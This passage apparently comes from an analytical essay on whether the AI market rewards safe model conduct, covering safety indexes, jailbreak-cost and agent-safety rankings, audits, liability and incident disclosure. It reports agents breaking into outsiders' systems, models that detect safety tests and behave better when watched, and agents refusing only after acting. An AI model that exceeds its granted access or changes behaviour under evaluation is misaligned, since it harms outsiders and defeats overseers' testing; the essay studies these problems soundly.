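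This doesn't mean that businesses pay for conduct, because Anthropic and OpenAI also make some of the most capable models, and rich companies can afford more safety researchers. The institute also used Arena's capability rankings to help choose which companies to grade, which makes it even harder to tell whether businesses are paying for conduct.

Changes over time are more informative, and they give no sign that buyers use the index. In July xAI fell from fourth place to seventh and received an F, yet its share of businesses rose from 4.0% to 6.3% by October. OpenAI's grade dropped from C+ to C, and its share rose by about a point. Other changes in those months could have hidden a small penalty.

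eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) presents the index as relevant to companies overseeing their AI suppliers, but warns that the scores don't certify how safely a particular model performs. The surveys of how companies choose AI suppliers don't list developers' safety ratings among the main reasons. A large customer might still consult the index privately during a supplier review.

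Buyers would have good reasons to use it cautiously. Only one of the six areas, current harms, concerns demonstrated outcomes, and it counts for a sixth of the overall score. The institute can't verify what companies say about themselves, and four of the nine companies didn't answer its survey. The grade also partly reflects whistleblowing policy, so a buyer can learn little from it about whether an agent will leave its files alone.

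Tests of individual models avoid some of these problems. The research organization FAR.AI measured how much an attacker would have to spend to get each of four models to help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro could each be made to help for under $300, while Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood the attempts. A dollar figure is easier to interpret than a letter grade, but this one measures how well a model protects outsiders, which the buyer has little reason to pay for.

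Artificial Analysis' safety index has a similar emphasis. It scores models on both refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones, because a model that refused everything would otherwise come first. It leaves deception and sycophancy for future versions, so it omits much of the hidden behavior that buyers most need help detecting.

Arena published its first safety ranking for agents in December. It ran 15 openly downloadable models five times each on 735 dangerous requests taken from real conversations (凤凰网科技's *首份AI智能体安全榜出炉* (2026)). On average, the models complied in about 15% of runs. The worst, MiniMax's M3.1 Flash, complied in 44.2% of runs and at least once in five attempts on 68.3% of requests. If every run had independently had a 44.2% chance of compliance, it would have complied at least once on about 95% of requests, so it must refuse some requests reliably. Whether a ranking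 should use the share of runs or the share of requests depends on how persistent the attacker is.

Arena also found that in 29.5% of cases a model refused after it had already taken some action. Someone who read only the final answer would think the model had behaved well. Arena has not yet applied the test to GPT, Claude or Gemini, the models most businesses pay for.

Capability is easier to rank reliably than conduct, because recognizing a test can lead a model to behave better but doesn't help it solve a difficult problem. OpenAI has said that its newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers, according to a report from The Decoder listed by AIAIAI.FYI's *AI safety*. A good conduct score may therefore measure only how a model behaves when it detects a test, while buyers want to know how it behaves the rest of the time. Gray Swan keeps its test questions private,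 which stops developers from training on them but doesn't stop a model from recognizing a test.

### Who would pay under audits, liability and disclosure?

Audits, liability and incident disclosure would each change who pays for bad behavior. Their effects depend on which part of alignment is at stake.

| Remedy | Behavior the buyer notices | Behavior the buyer can't check | Harm to outsiders |
|---|---|---|---|
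| Outside audits | Little change | Sellers pay for better behavior and can charge for it if buyers see the results | Sellers pay if the audit standard covers it |
| Liability | Sellers pay damages as well as losing sales | Sellers pay if the behavior comes to light | Sellers or buyers pay, depending on the law |
| Incident disclosure | Little change | Sellers that report lose sales | Sellers pay if buyers care or feel at risk |

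#### Audits

Published audits are the most direct answer to the lemons problem. Los Angeles County did something similar for restaurant kitchens, which customers can't see either. From 1998 it had restaurants display their hygiene grades from inspectors at the door. Jin and Leslie (2003), in *The Effect of Information on Product Quality*, found that inspection scores improved and that restaurants' revenue became more sensitive to hygiene.

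The White House accord of September 2026 doesn't yet give AI buyers anything comparable. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceXAI signed it (Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #83*). In December they agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year, and to adopt minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027. The pledges are voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work (Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). None of the dated commitments requires a company to publish what its auditor finds.

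The accord could still help outsiders. The promised controls are meant to ensure that models "do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways", according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. The summer's break-ins were unexpected access of this kind. An auditor who found weak controls could press the company to fix them even if customers never heard about the problem, but the company could ignore the advice.

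The companies will also choose and presumably pay their own auditors, which gives auditors a reason to be lenient. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a test of one remedy among polluting factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Under the usual system, auditors tended to report emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were higher. The researchers assigned auditors to some factories at random, paid them from a central fund and had others recheck their work. Those auditors reported more truthfully, and the factories they audited polluted less.

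The White House could copy that design, and Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that it is considering making the accord binding. Congress may go further. Three bills would set up a regulator to test advanced models and block dangerous ones, and one, the MONITOR Act, would require approval before release (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, *The strongest AI bills yet*, 2026). A license would protect outsiders whether or not customers would pay for that protection.

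#### Liability

Liability works without informed or public-spirited customers, because it makes someone who could have prevented the damage pay for it. In the example of the stranger's server, the customer saves $100 and the stranger loses $1,000. If the stranger could always recover that loss, the shortcut would no longer be worth taking. If only one victim in twenty recovered the loss, the expected liability would be $50 and the shortcut would still be worth taking. At least one victim in ten would have to recover the loss to remove the gain from the shortcut.

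Many victims wouldn't be compensated. Some may not know that an agent entered their systems, as Australia didn't for months after the Medicare breach. Others couldn't prove which company's agent did it, and no developer could pay for a catastrophe. Insurers have been excluding AI from their policies, which could leave victims of smaller companies with nobody able to pay.

Liability is also unsettled. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) describes uncertainty over whether to hold AI's developers or its buyers accountable. If buyers have to pay, they will want better-behaved models, but they can't choose them without reliable information about how models behave. Making developers pay avoids that problem, though they may object that a customer gave the agent too much access.

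Current lawsuits concern harm to users more than harm to outsiders. In October, eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI under consumer-protection law, claiming that ChatGPT harms minors (Hashim and Irwin 2026, *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground*). If such cases succeed, they could make unhealthy flattery expensive for developers even when users enjoy it.

#### Disclosure

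Disclosure is cheaper than an audit, but it can penalize honest developers. Journalists could report on each of the 19 cases that OpenAI published, while a developer that never looked for such cases would have had none to publish.

Suppose one company detects 18 of the 20 times its agents misbehave, while another detects only four of 40. If both publish everything they find, the second company will look better even though its agents misbehaved twice as many times. To compare the published totals, buyers would need to know how hard each company looked for misconduct and how much work its agents did.

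A developer also has to decide whether to report an incident it finds. If reporting it would cost $10 million in lost sales and getting caught hiding it would cost $30 million, hiding it has the lower expected cost whenever the chance of discovery is below one in three. A calculation like this could explain OpenAI's delay in telling Australia about the Medicare breach, but so could confusion inside the company.

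Customers can't correct this by treating silence as a bad sign, because they don't know whether a silent developer has anything to report. SpaceXAI wasn't among the developers that disclosed break-ins from July to October, which could mean that it had none, that it missed them or that it kept quiet. The economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom showed separately in 1981 that buyers should treat silence as a bad sign, and that all but the worst sellers would then speak up, if buyers know a seller has information and the seller can prove what it says.

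So far the penalty for honesty looks small, at least among businesses, since the shares of businesses paying OpenAI and Anthropic rose slightly after the two companies' disclosures began. This weakens the objection, but it also weakens the hope that disclosure would make customers punish misconduct. The penalty may have been smaller because rivals made similar admissions.

Mandatory reporting would remove most of the advantage developers get from staying silent about incidents. Trump's AI task force has asked Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who justified Anthropic's designation as a supply-chain risk, to set up a way to report incidents. One model is aviation, where American pilots have been able to report mistakes confidentially to NASA since 1976. Regulators generally waive the penalty if the mistake was unintentional and the pilot reports it promptly. A similar system would encourage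 AI developers to report more and help them learn from each other's failures, but if the reports stayed confidential, customers still couldn't use them to choose a supplier.
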